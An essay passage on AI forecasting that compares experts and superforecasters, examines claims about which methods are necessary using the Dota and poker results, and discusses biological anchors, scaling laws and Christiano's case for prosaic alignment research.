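Experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) both raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This doesn't show whether their earlier forecasts were too cautious, because it is a change of opinion and not a scored result. Specialist knowledge may not give forecasters much of an advantage. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts in a 2022 tournament were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Those questions covered climate change, nuclear war and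 pandemics as well as AI.

These scores don't measure how well experts judge which methods are necessary. The poker forecast was accurate, but it came true through a specialised method. Testing beliefs about necessity would require experts to make predictions such as that no agent without hierarchy will reach professional level at a particular game within 1,000 petaflop/s-days. Irpan's 2017 statement that current approaches could not solve Dota is closer to this than most, and it was wrong for the restricted game. One such case is a reason to ask for more such forecasts, but not to assume that every claim of necessity is mistaken.

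### Preparing for AI built from known techniques

Hilton and colleagues discuss what their results mean for biological anchors, a forecasting method Ajeya Cotra developed in 2020. The method uses the human brain to estimate how large a network would have to be to transform the economy, then uses scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train it. In their experiments, the best network size grew with compute at broadly similar rates in reinforcement learning and language modelling. Scaling laws make such forecasts more explicit, but the forecasts are still imprecise because the 2,000-fold difference between Dota and digit labelling means the estimated compute depends heavily on which task a forecaster treats as typical.

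AI safety researchers don't necessarily need a precise forecast to decide what to work on. In his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano argued that people might build very advanced AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. They could then have a powerful system without knowing how to make it do what they want. He therefore thought researchers should study how to make systems built from known techniques safe, instead of waiting to see what advanced AI would look like.

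The Dota result supports the first step of this argument, because a known algorithm achieved something that many researchers thought would need a new one. Language models trained with simple rewards are stronger evidence because they can do a much wider range of useful work. Christiano's case requires only a reasonable chance that known techniques will be enough, so the failures of plain PPO in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Minecraft* don't refute it. They count against the stronger claim that existing algorithms will master every task with enough compute. The Dota result doesn't show when advanced AI will arrive or whether it would be safe or dangerous.
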